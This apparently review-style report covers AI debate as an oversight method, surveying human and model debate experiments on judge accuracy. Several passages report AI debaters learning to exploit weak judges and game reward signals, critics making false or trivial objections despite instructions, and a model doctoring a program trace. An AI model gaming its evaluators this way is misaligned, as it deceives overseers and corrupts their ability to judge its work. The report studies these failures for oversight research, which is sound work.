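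Two experiments from 2026 differ on whether debate training teaches models to exploit their judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rates the outputs instead of a person. It reports that debate training reduces reward hacking, which means getting a high rating by exploiting flaws in how the ratings work. This counts against the idea that training to win simply makes models more manipulative. But Carro and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained on mathematical problems learned to exploit a weaker model judge, even though accuracy rose. Such tricks could help a debater defend a true answer as well as a false one, so an honest debater might learn them too.

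### Honest people who said false things

People also use false arguments for true answers. In at least one New York debate, an honest debater lied on purpose, which the rules did not forbid. The question was about the relationship between Evelyn and Perat, a powerful telepath, in the story "Stalemate in Space". The correct answer was that Perat trusted Evelyn because she had fooled him. The dishonest debater argued that Perat had read her true thoughts and manipulated her into shooting her own father.

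Evelyn shot her father, but the honest debater lied and said that another woman had done it while Evelyn watched. The judge at first moved to 75 per cent confidence in the correct answer. The dishonest debater then pointed out that the story places only Evelyn and Perat on the balcony where the shooting happens. The honest debater could not produce evidence of another woman, and the judge ended at 99 per cent confidence in the wrong answer. Under the scoring rule, the honest debater scored −6.6, compared with −0.4 if the debate had ended at 75 per cent.

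The lie was probably unnecessary. The honest debater had also quoted a line as evidence that Evelyn could avoid Perat's telepathic probe without much difficulty, and the judge noted that the opponent had not answered it. The honest debater could have admitted the shooting and argued that it did not show Perat knew her real thoughts. Because the honest debater denied it, the dishonest debater could use the shooting, which did happen, to discredit the correct answer.

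Irving and colleagues proposed that judges rule against anyone caught lying. That rule would have produced the same wrong verdict here. Over many debates, though, losses like this could teach a model not to lie when it has the correct answer. That would only work if opponents reliably exposed the lies, as this one did.

The 8 per cent in the table doesn't measure how often honest debaters say false things, because it only covers debates that the judge got wrong. In a debate about a story called "Rx", the question asked for the specialties of two doctors. The official answer was "unknown", and the other option was "blood, brain". Both were mistaken, since the story says that the doctors represent medicine and surgery. The debater assigned "blood, brain" said so at the start and quoted the passage. The honest debater claimed that the doctors had no specialties and shared their tasks equally.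 The judge chose the official answer with 60 per cent confidence, so the verdict counted as correct and the error analysis left out the false claim.

To find out whether training makes honest debaters less truthful, researchers would have to check claims in debates the honest side won as well as those it lost. samarnesen predicts that a model trained to debate will avoid arguments an opponent could defeat or expose as lies, whereas a model trained as a consultant will be more willing to use plausible falsehoods. One proposed test is to show another model only a debater's quotations and ask which answer they support. Another is to read transcripts for falsehoods that are easy to check. Researchers could apply both tests to the honest side before and after training, and to people arguing for the same answers. They could also vary the opponent's strength to see whether honest debaters become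 more truthful when they are more likely to get caught.

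## What happens to judge accuracy as debaters get stronger

Judges in the New York experiment were right 84 per cent of the time when students argued. Debate is meant for systems that argue much better than students, so we need to know whether accuracy rises or falls as debaters improve. It should rise if extra skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest side, and fall if the reverse is true. If it falls, the good result with human debaters will have given us false confidence.

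### An invented example

Suppose the log-odds of a correct verdict are

a + bh − cd,

where h and d are the skills of the honest and dishonest debaters, b is how much a unit of honest skill helps the judge, and c is how much a unit of dishonest skill hurts. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 84 per cent the odds are 5.25 to 1, so the log-odds are 1.66. If we measure skill from the students' level, h and d both start at zero and a is 1.66.

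The coefficients below are invented. Each row adds the same amount of skill to both sides.

| Units of skill added to each side | Accuracy if b = 0.5 and c = 0.9 | Accuracy if b = 0.9 and c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 84% |
| 1 | 78% | 89% |
| 3 | 61% | 95% |
| 5 | 42% | 97% |

When both sides improve equally, only the difference between b and c matters. The human score gives us only a, which is the same in both columns.

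Experiments with weaker and stronger models can show whether judge accuracy rises or falls as debaters get stronger, but a rise can have several causes. The honest arguments may have improved, or the stronger models may have been worse at lying or less willing to do it. Accuracy might also have risen just as much without an opponent, in which case debate didn't cause the increase.

### Rating honest and dishonest arguments separately

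Radhakrishnan (2023), at the AI company Anthropic, made an early attempt to train debaters with reinforcement learning. The models argued over two-choice questions from QuALITY, and each had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The debates lasted a single turn, which left little room for rebuttal, and no people judged them, so the results could not show how a human judge would respond.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measured how judge accuracy changes with debater skill. They kept the hidden passage and the verified quotations, and gave each debater up to 150 words in each of three rounds. They started with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic and made stronger debaters by best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N versions of an argument and a second model, which cannot see the passage, picks the one it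 rates most likely to persuade a judge. Some debaters also revised their arguments in response to criticism.

This produced 20 debaters, who played four matches each against one another with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Khan and colleagues then calculated Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. If the honest debater's rating is C and the dishonest debater's is I, the probability of a correct verdict is

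1 / (1 + 10^((I − C)/400)).

The log-odds of a correct verdict are therefore proportional to C − I, as in the invented example. When the honest side leads by 200 points, the judge is right 76 per cent of the time.

Khan and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and that this advantage was larger for models that were more persuasive overall. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a separate set of questions, and the judge's accuracy correlated strongly with the debater's rating. With the best-of-16 version of GPT-4-Turbo on both sides, the model judge was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without help and 92.5 per cent when it could read the story.

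In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as consultants became more persuasive, and it was 54 per cent with best-of-16 sampling. This is partly due to how consultancy works, since a judge who always sides with the consultant is right only half of the time. Debate's lead over consultancy can therefore grow even when judges become no more accurate in debate. In this experiment they did become more accurate in debate, so the lead did not grow only because accuracy in consultancy fell.

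It is harder to say whether accuracy rose because honest arguments got better. Khan and colleagues also ran debates with human judges. When they read the debates those judges got wrong, the most common problem was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotations. Choosing from 16 attempts should help with that. It may help a dishonest debater less, since the story may not contain a passage that supports the wrong answer well. This would explain why b exceeded c, but only if the judge can trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is correct.

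Khan and colleagues say that their models' earlier training tended to make them argue well for correct answers and poorly for incorrect ones. They suggest that selecting for persuasiveness helped dishonest consultants more because it let them explore deceptive approaches. It's unclear how much more deceptive a model could become. Best-of-16 sampling only chooses among arguments a model is already fairly likely to write, whereas training can make a model use arguments it would almost never write otherwise. Khan and colleagues describe their result as "weak evidence" that debate is truthful under optimal play.

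### Smaller gains in 2024

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested whether the pattern extended beyond hidden stories by adding tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and multimodal reasoning (text with images), where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Stronger debaters still tended to raise judge accuracy, but by less. Debate's advantage over consultancy was also smaller on these tasks. Carro and colleagues note that, without hidden information, judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered directly. Part of the effect in Khan and colleagues' experiment therefore probably came from better debaters finding better quotations, which can't help a judge who already has all the evidence.

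*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* returned to hidden stories but trained the model instead of selecting from its outputs. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement. This fits the earlier pattern, but the gain is modest, and the trained debaters' heavier use of quotations may explain some of it.

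### A critic who can agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) returned to tasks where nothing is hidden from the judge, using competitive programming problems and the visual logic puzzles of the benchmark ARC-AGI-2. One model proposes a solution. A copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether it agrees. Both argue their positions, and a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

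Elasky and colleagues mainly report macro-F1, the average of one score for recognising correct solutions and another for recognising incorrect ones. They chose it because it does not reward a judge for accepting everything. If 60.8 per cent of the proposed solutions are correct, a judge that accepts them all is 60.8 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

A rewritten online account of the study, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems, bringing the number of comparisons to eight. The middle columns give the judge's macro-F1, and the last column gives the difference in plain accuracy between full debate and consultancy.

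| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate | Accuracy gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 | 10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 | 7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 1.3 |
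| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 | 0.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 | 2.5 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 | 5.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 1.5 |

Debate did significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight comparisons. But consultancy is sometimes a poor baseline, because hearing a one-sided defence can make the judge less accurate. With gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 when it saw the solution without any arguments, so debate only undid the harm caused by the one-sided defence. Debate beat the solution alone by about 0.05 or more in just four comparisons.

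When Elasky and colleagues gave the stronger Qwen judge a simpler prompt for the programming problems, debate's lead over the consultancy baseline fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points of macro-F1, because consultancy improved while the debate score hardly changed.

In the original five comparisons, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. The gap in general ability between debater and judge does not explain where debate helped. On programming, the weaker Qwen debater solved 65 per cent of the problems by itself and its judge solved 52 per cent. The stronger Qwen pair were closer together, at 74 and 65 per cent, but only they benefited from debate.

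Elasky and colleagues describe a programming problem that asked for a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number. The proposed code rejected totals smaller than the number of points, n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the code. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case where the code fails. With three points, the minimum is 5, so the code should reject a total of 3, but it doesn't. The judge worked through the case and rejected the code.

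In another problem, the gpt-oss critic correctly said that the code failed when the input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, but the code contained no such rule. The honest argument was good enough, but the judge rejected it with high confidence.

These results show that a better critic can help, but they are little evidence about better liars. Nobody had to defend an answer they thought was wrong, and the critic could agree with the proposer. A commenter on the online account objected that this was a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, and the researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. The study therefore provides evidence about b in the example, but almost none about c. The stronger debaters also had stronger judges, so we can't attribute the differences between pairs to the debaters alone.

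The judges may also have relied on the critic's opinion more than its arguments. Where debate helped in the original comparisons, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's score as a classifier. With the stronger Qwen pair on programming, the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it catches, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The questions the critic got wrong were probably harder, which would explain some of the gap. Even so, Elasky and colleagues think much of debate's benefit probably comes from judges approving what a more capable critic says. That works when the critic is honest but could fail badly if it is deceptive.

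### Making one side stronger at a time

Most of these experiments improve both debaters together. The research group Arcadia Alignment varied each debater's strength separately, without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some debates, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer chose the best of several solutions, the critic chose the most damaging of several critiques, or both.

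The experiments measured how often the chosen solution was correct, because a developer training a model would care about that. On programming problems without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge scored highest made the proposer win more often but give correct solutions less often. Adding an ordinary critic removed this problem. On a set of logic puzzles, choosing by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points even without a critic.

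Having an opponent often affected accuracy, but making the critic stronger as well had no measurable effect. A rebuttal round helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs, where the proposer benefited more from extra time to think before answering.

This null result is weak evidence. The main experiment used only 28 questions, partly because writing so many arguments cost about $500 per question, and the estimates became noisier as the selection became stricter. To save money, the researchers also turned off the debaters' private reasoning, so a critic would often raise several false objections before finding a real flaw. By then the judge had reason to doubt the critic. A critic that could reason privately before speaking might gain more from extra skill.

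### Training debaters on mathematics

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closer to the original proposal because it trains the debaters over many steps of reinforcement learning. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class problems similar to those in a demanding American school mathematics competition. The model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who criticises it. A smaller model votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the fraction of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the remaining fraction. The researchers used the true answers to measure progress but not to train the debaters.

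For comparison, they trained the model with the same judge but no critic, and also with the true answers as the reward. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 per cent with the judge alone, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent with the true answers. Debate closed 2.1 of the 4.7 points between the other two, or about 45 per cent of the gap.

Most of the improvement came from training with the judge alone. The judge model could itself solve 66.7 per cent of these problems, and the trained model started slightly below that. Training without debate took it about six points above the judge's level, and debate added another two. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.9 per cent, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

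The larger difference appeared as training continued. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. The model had learned to influence the judge in ways unrelated to the mathematics. One such behaviour appeared in about 90 per cent of its solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training. With debate, the judge's performance stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability may matter more than the extra two points, because a developer who doesn't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

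Some of the stability could come from slower learning. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each training batch trained the model to solve problems, so the debate model would have changed less by any given step even if the critic had contributed nothing. But debate also reached a higher peak, which slower learning would not obviously produce.

In this experiment, debate stopped the judge from becoming less accurate as the debaters improved, but it did not make the judge more accurate. That looks more like b and c being roughly equal than like the clear advantage for honesty in Khan and colleagues' tournament. When the researchers matched earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob against each other, both sides improved at first and then seemed to level off. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle between honesty and lying that Irving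 and colleagues had feared.

Alice's solutions improved during training. Bob learned to point out steps she really had skipped, but he also learned to make trivial objections. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, and by the end he rarely did. Some versions of Bob had instructions to confirm correct solutions, but they learned the same behaviour because the reward for winning outweighed the instructions.

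The researchers also tried training Bob alone with the true answers. He learned to judge fairly well whether Alice was right when they rewarded him for doing so, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change. In either case, an honest debater that knows the right answer can still gain little from extra training, because the judge limits what it can achieve.

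### When the judge becomes the weak point

The good result with Gemini depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticism. In early trials without a limit, Bob soon won on almost every problem by exploiting a weakness in the judge. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, and the researchers think that without some such restriction, debate training would probably lead debaters to exploit the judge. The limits also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake in full, so they can reduce b as well as c.

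The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Exploitation began sooner, and many of Bob's criticisms contained false claims that the judge believed. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable, and her solutions were nearly as accurate as those from debate with the normal judge. In early trials with the normal judge, adding a reply had made no difference.

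This makes later rounds more valuable than they were for Elasky and colleagues, whose judges did about as well after one critique as after a full debate. Studies also disagree about how much it matters to train the critic. Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from making the critic stronger, whereas in DeepMind's early trials, debating against a critic that did not learn was no better than having no critic. Long training puts much more pressure on the judge than choosing the best of ten or twenty attempts does, so an untrained critic may be good enough when choosing among attempts but too weak for long training.

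In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the debaters did learn to exploit their judge, even as the solutions became more accurate. The critic made unfounded objections that the judge accepted, and this got worse during training. Accuracy also rose without a critic, so debate doesn't explain the whole improvement. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* attributes the different outcome partly to the task. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of the problems, and they had restricted how much it could reason before answering. The critic may have had little left to learn about finding real mistakes.

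Solutions can improve even as the judge gets worse. Suppose a hostile critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 30 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of incorrect ones. If 80 per cent of the solutions are correct, the judge is right only 42 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9). But a correct solution still earns three times the reward of an incorrect one on average, so training continues to favour correct solutions. These figures are invented, but they show that judge accuracy, the measure used in every human experiment, may not indicate how well debate would work as a training method.

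### How the trend from GPT-4 to people has held up

In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the more skilled students and took the results as evidence that skill makes debate more reliable and consultancy less reliable. However, neither difference in accuracy was large enough to rule out chance.

The evidence so far supports the prediction about consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive consultants misled judges more often, and DeepMind's model learned to exploit its judge when there was no critic.

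Judge accuracy has risen with debater strength only under some conditions. Khan and colleagues found a clear upward trend when the judge couldn't see the story and quotations from it were verified, the same setting as the human experiment. When the judge can see all the evidence, the gains have been smaller and have depended on the critic knowing something the judge doesn't. Under long training, the best result so far is that the judge's accuracy holds steady, and this has required limits on what the critic can write.

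Whether debates raise or lower accuracy can also depend on the judge, even when the debaters stay the same. Carro and colleagues tested several models as judges. With no instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, though the fall could be due to chance. A trend measured with one judge may therefore not hold for another.

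Judge accuracy may depend more on the gap in ability between debaters and judge than on the debaters' skill alone. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues examined four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but success fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger. The New York debaters and judges were close in ability, so their result provides little evidence about how well debate would work across a large gap.

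## Whether judges respond to people and models alike

A judge can reach the right verdict for reasons that have nothing to do with the arguments. If the New York judges caught some liars by signs that only people give, their accuracy will not carry over to debates between models. It may also not carry over if a judge weighs the same words differently when she thinks a model wrote them.

### Signs that give a liar away

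A tell is a sign that gives a liar away without bearing on the argument. Irving and Askell's examples in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* are tone of voice, eye contact and the extra time a person needs to construct a plausible lie. One of their conditions for a useful experiment is that it has no tells, because honest people might otherwise win for reasons that would not apply to an AI system.

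A judge can do better than chance by relying on a tell, even an unreliable one. Suppose 40 per cent of dishonest debaters show a certain sign, and so do 10 per cent of honest ones. A judge who ignores the arguments, votes against a debater who is the only one to show the sign, and otherwise guesses will be right 65 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.58 × 0.5). If the debaters are models that show the sign equally often whether they are honest or dishonest, she will be right only half the time. These figures are invented, but an experiment with human debaters that reports only accuracy cannot rule out that such signs contributed to the result.

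Putting the debate in writing removes voice and eye contact. To hide delays, Irving and Askell suggest showing judges a finished transcript, though they accept that other tells might remain. But judges reading a finished transcript can't ask questions, and an uncorrected misunderstanding had ruined their first trial with experts. In the second trial, one judge asked questions during the debate and other judges read the transcript afterwards, which gave them the benefit of the questions without showing how long anyone took to answer.

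Michael and colleagues kept the judge in the debate and released the two speeches together. They hid the participants' identities until everyone had filled in a feedback form. Because they assigned sides at random, a judge who recognised a writer learned nothing about which answer was right, unless she knew how that person wrote when lying. A judge could know this in a group of 19 people who debated one another for months. Judges can also still see vague wording and unanswered questions in any written debate.

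### Signs in models' arguments

Models show signs of their own when they defend a wrong answer. Researchers at New York University found several when they had models argue about short computer programs in front of judges who could not program. The judge saw a function, an input and two possible outputs, and could question the models and search the web. One function counted the sentences that begin with the word "I", and the input was "Hello world". The correct output was 0, but the model acting as consultant had to defend 1, and it claimed that the input met the condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense. The judge noticed this wording and the lack of evidence, and decided that the consultant was wrong.

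Other judges caught a debater arguing for its opponent's answer and a consultant claiming that 14 is less than 5. But signs like these can be ambiguous. One judge believed a consultant because it gave the same evidence whatever it was asked, which could equally have meant that it had no other evidence.

The researchers stopped after two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges did so well in the consultancies that the models were clearly too poor at lying to test whether debate helps. One judge worked through the code by hand. The models were GPT-4 Turbo and then Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone. Even when a second copy of Claude doctored a record of the program's steps to support the wrong answer, the dishonest side still made obvious mistakes. The researchers therefore did not count the pilots as evidence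 against debate.

Some of these signs are not strictly tells. A consultant that can't explain its answer may have no good explanation to give, and a judge who notices this is assessing the argument. Differences in layout are more clearly tells. Giving honest and dishonest models different instructions caused visible differences in the style or formatting of their speeches, so the researchers gave both sides the same instructions.

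Subtler differences may remain. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about contested factual claims and used two models to label its persuasion strategies. With judges who held mainstream views, consultants were labelled as appealing to critical thinking in 23 per cent of cases when they defended the wrong answer and 15 per cent when they defended the right one. If half of all consultants are wrong, a consultant who makes such an appeal is wrong about 61 per cent of the time. The appeal is a weak sign of a wrong answer at best, and the difference may simply reflect a shortage of evidence for wrong answers.

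A judge can tell from other habits that a model wrote the text, but not whether the model is lying. In the New York debates, GPT-4 repeated earlier quotations far more often than people did. When GPT-4 argues both sides, this habit helps the judge only if the dishonest copy repeats quotations more than the honest one. The same is true of a uniform style.

Training a model to win should remove a tell only if the judge used in training notices it and the model loses debates because of it. If that judge is also a model, tells that only people notice could remain, and training could add new ones that the judge misses. Evasion is harder to train away when the wrong answer has no good defence, because the model can change its wording but still has nothing relevant to say. Human debaters can also learn to hide their tells, but they get far less practice.

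### People judging debates between models

Experiments with human judges and AI debaters show whether people can use models' arguments at all. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges in the United States, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether claims were true, for example that home-made cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim for three rounds. They could cite reference sources, and the judges could question them. The researchers ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

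Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent with consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but about half of that difference came from consultancy making them less accurate. Among sceptical judges the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence that debate's advantage differs between the two groups is weak (p = 0.13).

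The two groups started with almost the same accuracy despite their different views, so general opinions about COVID-19 had little effect on judgments of these claims. A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was probably smaller.

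In their experiments on little-known science and technology, Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. One question was whether the American government in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights (true) or funded exploratory research and then gave up (false). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers. The other, which had not yet seen that speech, argued in its opening, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and each judge read one finished debate.

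The study had 507 participants across five experiments, but the rise in accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent comes from the 92 in the main debate group. A 95 per cent interval for the final figure runs from about 47 to 67 per cent, so these judges improved but did not clearly end up better than chance. Among those who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 per cent, so most were still wrong afterwards.

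More data from the same study strengthen the case. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them with others, and their accuracy had risen by 11 and 4 points before the discussion began. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48 to 59 per cent. After reading the debates, 58 judges switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, an imbalance very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). The widely quoted gain of 16 points comes from the group that improved most, so 10 points is a better estimate.

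The 80 judges reached 49 per cent after consultancy, and the gap between this and the 59 per cent could be due to chance (p = 0.11). But consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate, while debate raised it from 58 to 68 in the main group.

Counting the judges who changed their minds shows what the opponent contributed. The table gives the share of all judgments that changed in each direction. Some of the figures for Rahman and colleagues are calculated from the accuracies they report.

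| | Wrong to right, debate | Wrong to right, consultancy | Right to wrong, debate | Right to wrong, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | 15.5% | 15.4% | 8.6% | 22.9% |
| Carro and colleagues, main debate group | 20.7% | 20.0% | 4.3% | 22.5% |

In both studies, debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did, but far fewer judges gave up a right answer after a debate. We would expect this if the second debater mainly stops the first from misleading the judge, as seemed to happen in the debates between people in New York. Not every group of judges showed this pattern. Rahman and colleagues' sceptical judges showed no clear difference between the formats, and in one of Carro and colleagues' other groups, 13 per cent of judges moved from right to wrong after a debate.

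### Model judges and human arguments

Khan and colleagues tried the reverse combination and had a GPT-4 judge read the New York transcripts. Like the human judges, GPT-4 was more accurate with debates than with consultancies, and it agreed with the human judges much more often in debates. The team reported this informally, without figures.

Since GPT-4 had only the text, the advantage of debate in those transcripts can't depend entirely on something only a human participant would perceive. But GPT-4 may have picked up on tells in the wording, just as people can. The transcripts may also have included the human judge's comments, which would have made it easier for GPT-4 to agree with that judge. And the debaters were writing for a human judge. The team expected debaters who knew their judge was a language model to try strange strategies to exploit it, and thought these might well work.

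When GPT-4o judged the same claims as the human participants in Rahman and colleagues' study, it agreed with them 67.9 per cent of the time in debate and 52.2 per cent in consultancy. In debate, GPT-4o and people were almost equally accurate, at 69.8 and 70.1 per cent. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed about 58 per cent of the time, so they shared more mistakes than they would have by chance. They still reached different verdicts almost a third of the time, which comparing their accuracy alone would not have shown.

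Giving GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of the human judges did not make its verdicts in debate more like theirs. Its verdicts matched theirs 66.1 per cent of the time, although its accuracy rose to between 77 and 79 per cent.

In Carro and colleagues' study, reading debates sometimes made people more accurate and models less accurate. The researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with a false general belief, and its accuracy on the specific questions fell from 13 to 8 per cent after it read the debates. People who really held such beliefs improved. The instructions may explain part of this difference, since they required the model to answer from an assigned perspective and also to change its mind if the reasons were good enough. But accuracy also fell for the small model Gemma 3 4B, which had no assigned belief, from 72 to 48 per cent.

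These results matter for experiments like *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which used models in place of human judges. This substitution is another proxy and needs its own justification. It also can't show whether a human judge treats human and AI debaters alike, because testing that requires keeping the same judge and changing the debaters.

### Why the accuracy figures are not comparable

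Judges were right 84 per cent of the time with human debaters in New York, 70 per cent with GPT-4o and 58 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5. The judging conditions differed too much for these figures to show that people judge models less well than they judge other people, or that newer models are harder to judge. The New York judges had months of practice and could rely on verified quotations from a hidden story. The judges of Claude's debates were online participants who read one short debate, without a source text to check it against. The judges' starting accuracy also differed: it was near 50 per cent in New York, 63 per cent for Rahman and colleagues, and 41 per cent for Carro and colleagues.

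How much a judge is affected by who she thinks wrote the arguments could also depend on her prior beliefs. Suppose a debate should multiply her odds on the truth by 4, but she distrusts models and multiplies them by only 1.5. If she had no opinion beforehand, she still chooses the right answer, but with less confidence. If she began at 2 to 1 against the truth, the debate should bring her to 2 to 1 in favour, but her distrust leaves her at 4 to 3 against, and she chooses the wrong answer. The same distrust can therefore leave accuracy unchanged on questions about unfamiliar stories and reduce it on contested claims.

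The New York experiment avoided most of these problems by having the same group of judges assess both human and GPT-4 debaters on similar questions. But the judges exchanged specific advice on questioning GPT-4, which suggests they could tell when they were facing it. The small difference in their accuracy could reflect the quality of the arguments, their familiarity with each kind of debater, or their attitude to machines.

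Carro and colleagues came closer to concealing authorship in their group discussions. After the debate, some judges entered a chat room with other people and others entered one with two models, without being told which. About 10 per cent changed their answer in the human rooms and 14 per cent in the rooms with models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is loose because the researchers assigned the two models to opposite sides, whereas the people were free to say what they thought.

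### Testing people and models with the same judges

A better test would give one pool of judges the same questions with human and current AI debaters, under the same rules, without revealing who wrote what. No judge should see a question twice. The notation A(h, d) from the start of the report shows which debates the experiment needs:

| Honest debater | Dishonest debater | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
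| Person | Person | A(h₁, d₁) |
| Model | Person | A(h₂, d₁) |
| Person | Model | A(h₁, d₂) |
| Model | Model | A(h₂, d₂) |

The first, second and fourth rows give the two differences in the earlier formula. If the experimenters compared only the first row with the last, those differences could cancel out unnoticed. The third row shows whether an honest person can keep a dishonest model from winning.

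Concealment matters most in mixed debates, because a judge who recognises the model might vote for the person regardless of the arguments. Distrust of models can't favour either side when both debaters are models. Equal length limits, plain formatting and a fixed delay before each pair of speeches would remove the obvious clues. Another model could also rewrite every speech in the same neutral style, but it might repair a clumsy argument or remove a real sign of dishonesty. Running some debates with the rewriting and some without would show how much this mattered. After each debate, judges should also guess whether a person or a model wrote each side. If they guess much better than chance, concealment has failed.

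The experimenters could study the label's effect separately and cheaply by showing finished debates to new judges, telling a random half that people wrote them and the other half that models did. Both groups would read the same words, so any difference in their verdicts beyond chance would come from their beliefs about the author. To measure tells, or signs of lying, the experimenters could remove the question and the factual details from the speeches and ask readers which debater was lying. If readers did better than chance with human speeches but not with models' speeches, then judges' accuracy in human debates would come partly from tells that models don't give.

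The full experiment would need over a thousand debates across its four conditions to detect a ten-point difference from the New York figure, and three of those conditions need human debaters. The New York study took about six months to collect 154 human debates. Having several judges read each finished debate would reduce the number of debates needed, though verdicts on the same debate are not independent. Most of those judges would also have to rely on someone else's questions, as in Irving and Askell's second trial.

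## Whether models should now replace people as debaters

The matched experiment outlined above would be slow mainly because three of its four conditions need human debaters. Many researchers have stopped using human debaters. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. studied how people judge debates by recruiting human judges and having models argue. Using models as debaters is now the better choice for most questions about debate, but debates in which a person argues one side can still show some things that debates between two models can't.

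### What experimenters gain from using models

Researchers originally used human debaters because models could not argue, which is no longer true. Motmans adds, in the student essay *Social Scientists in the Quest for AI Alignment*, that experimenters no longer have to recruit experts to debate, which was expensive and inefficient.

Debates between people take a long time to collect. In the New York study, Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year from their first pilots to their final results, and ended with 250 sessions in which people did the arguing. Carro and colleagues used models to generate 200 debates, two versions for each of 100 questions, and collected more than 75,000 verdicts on them from model judges. Human judges are still slow, but any number of them can read the same finished debate. Michael and colleagues also expect researchers to test new rules much faster once the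 debaters are models.

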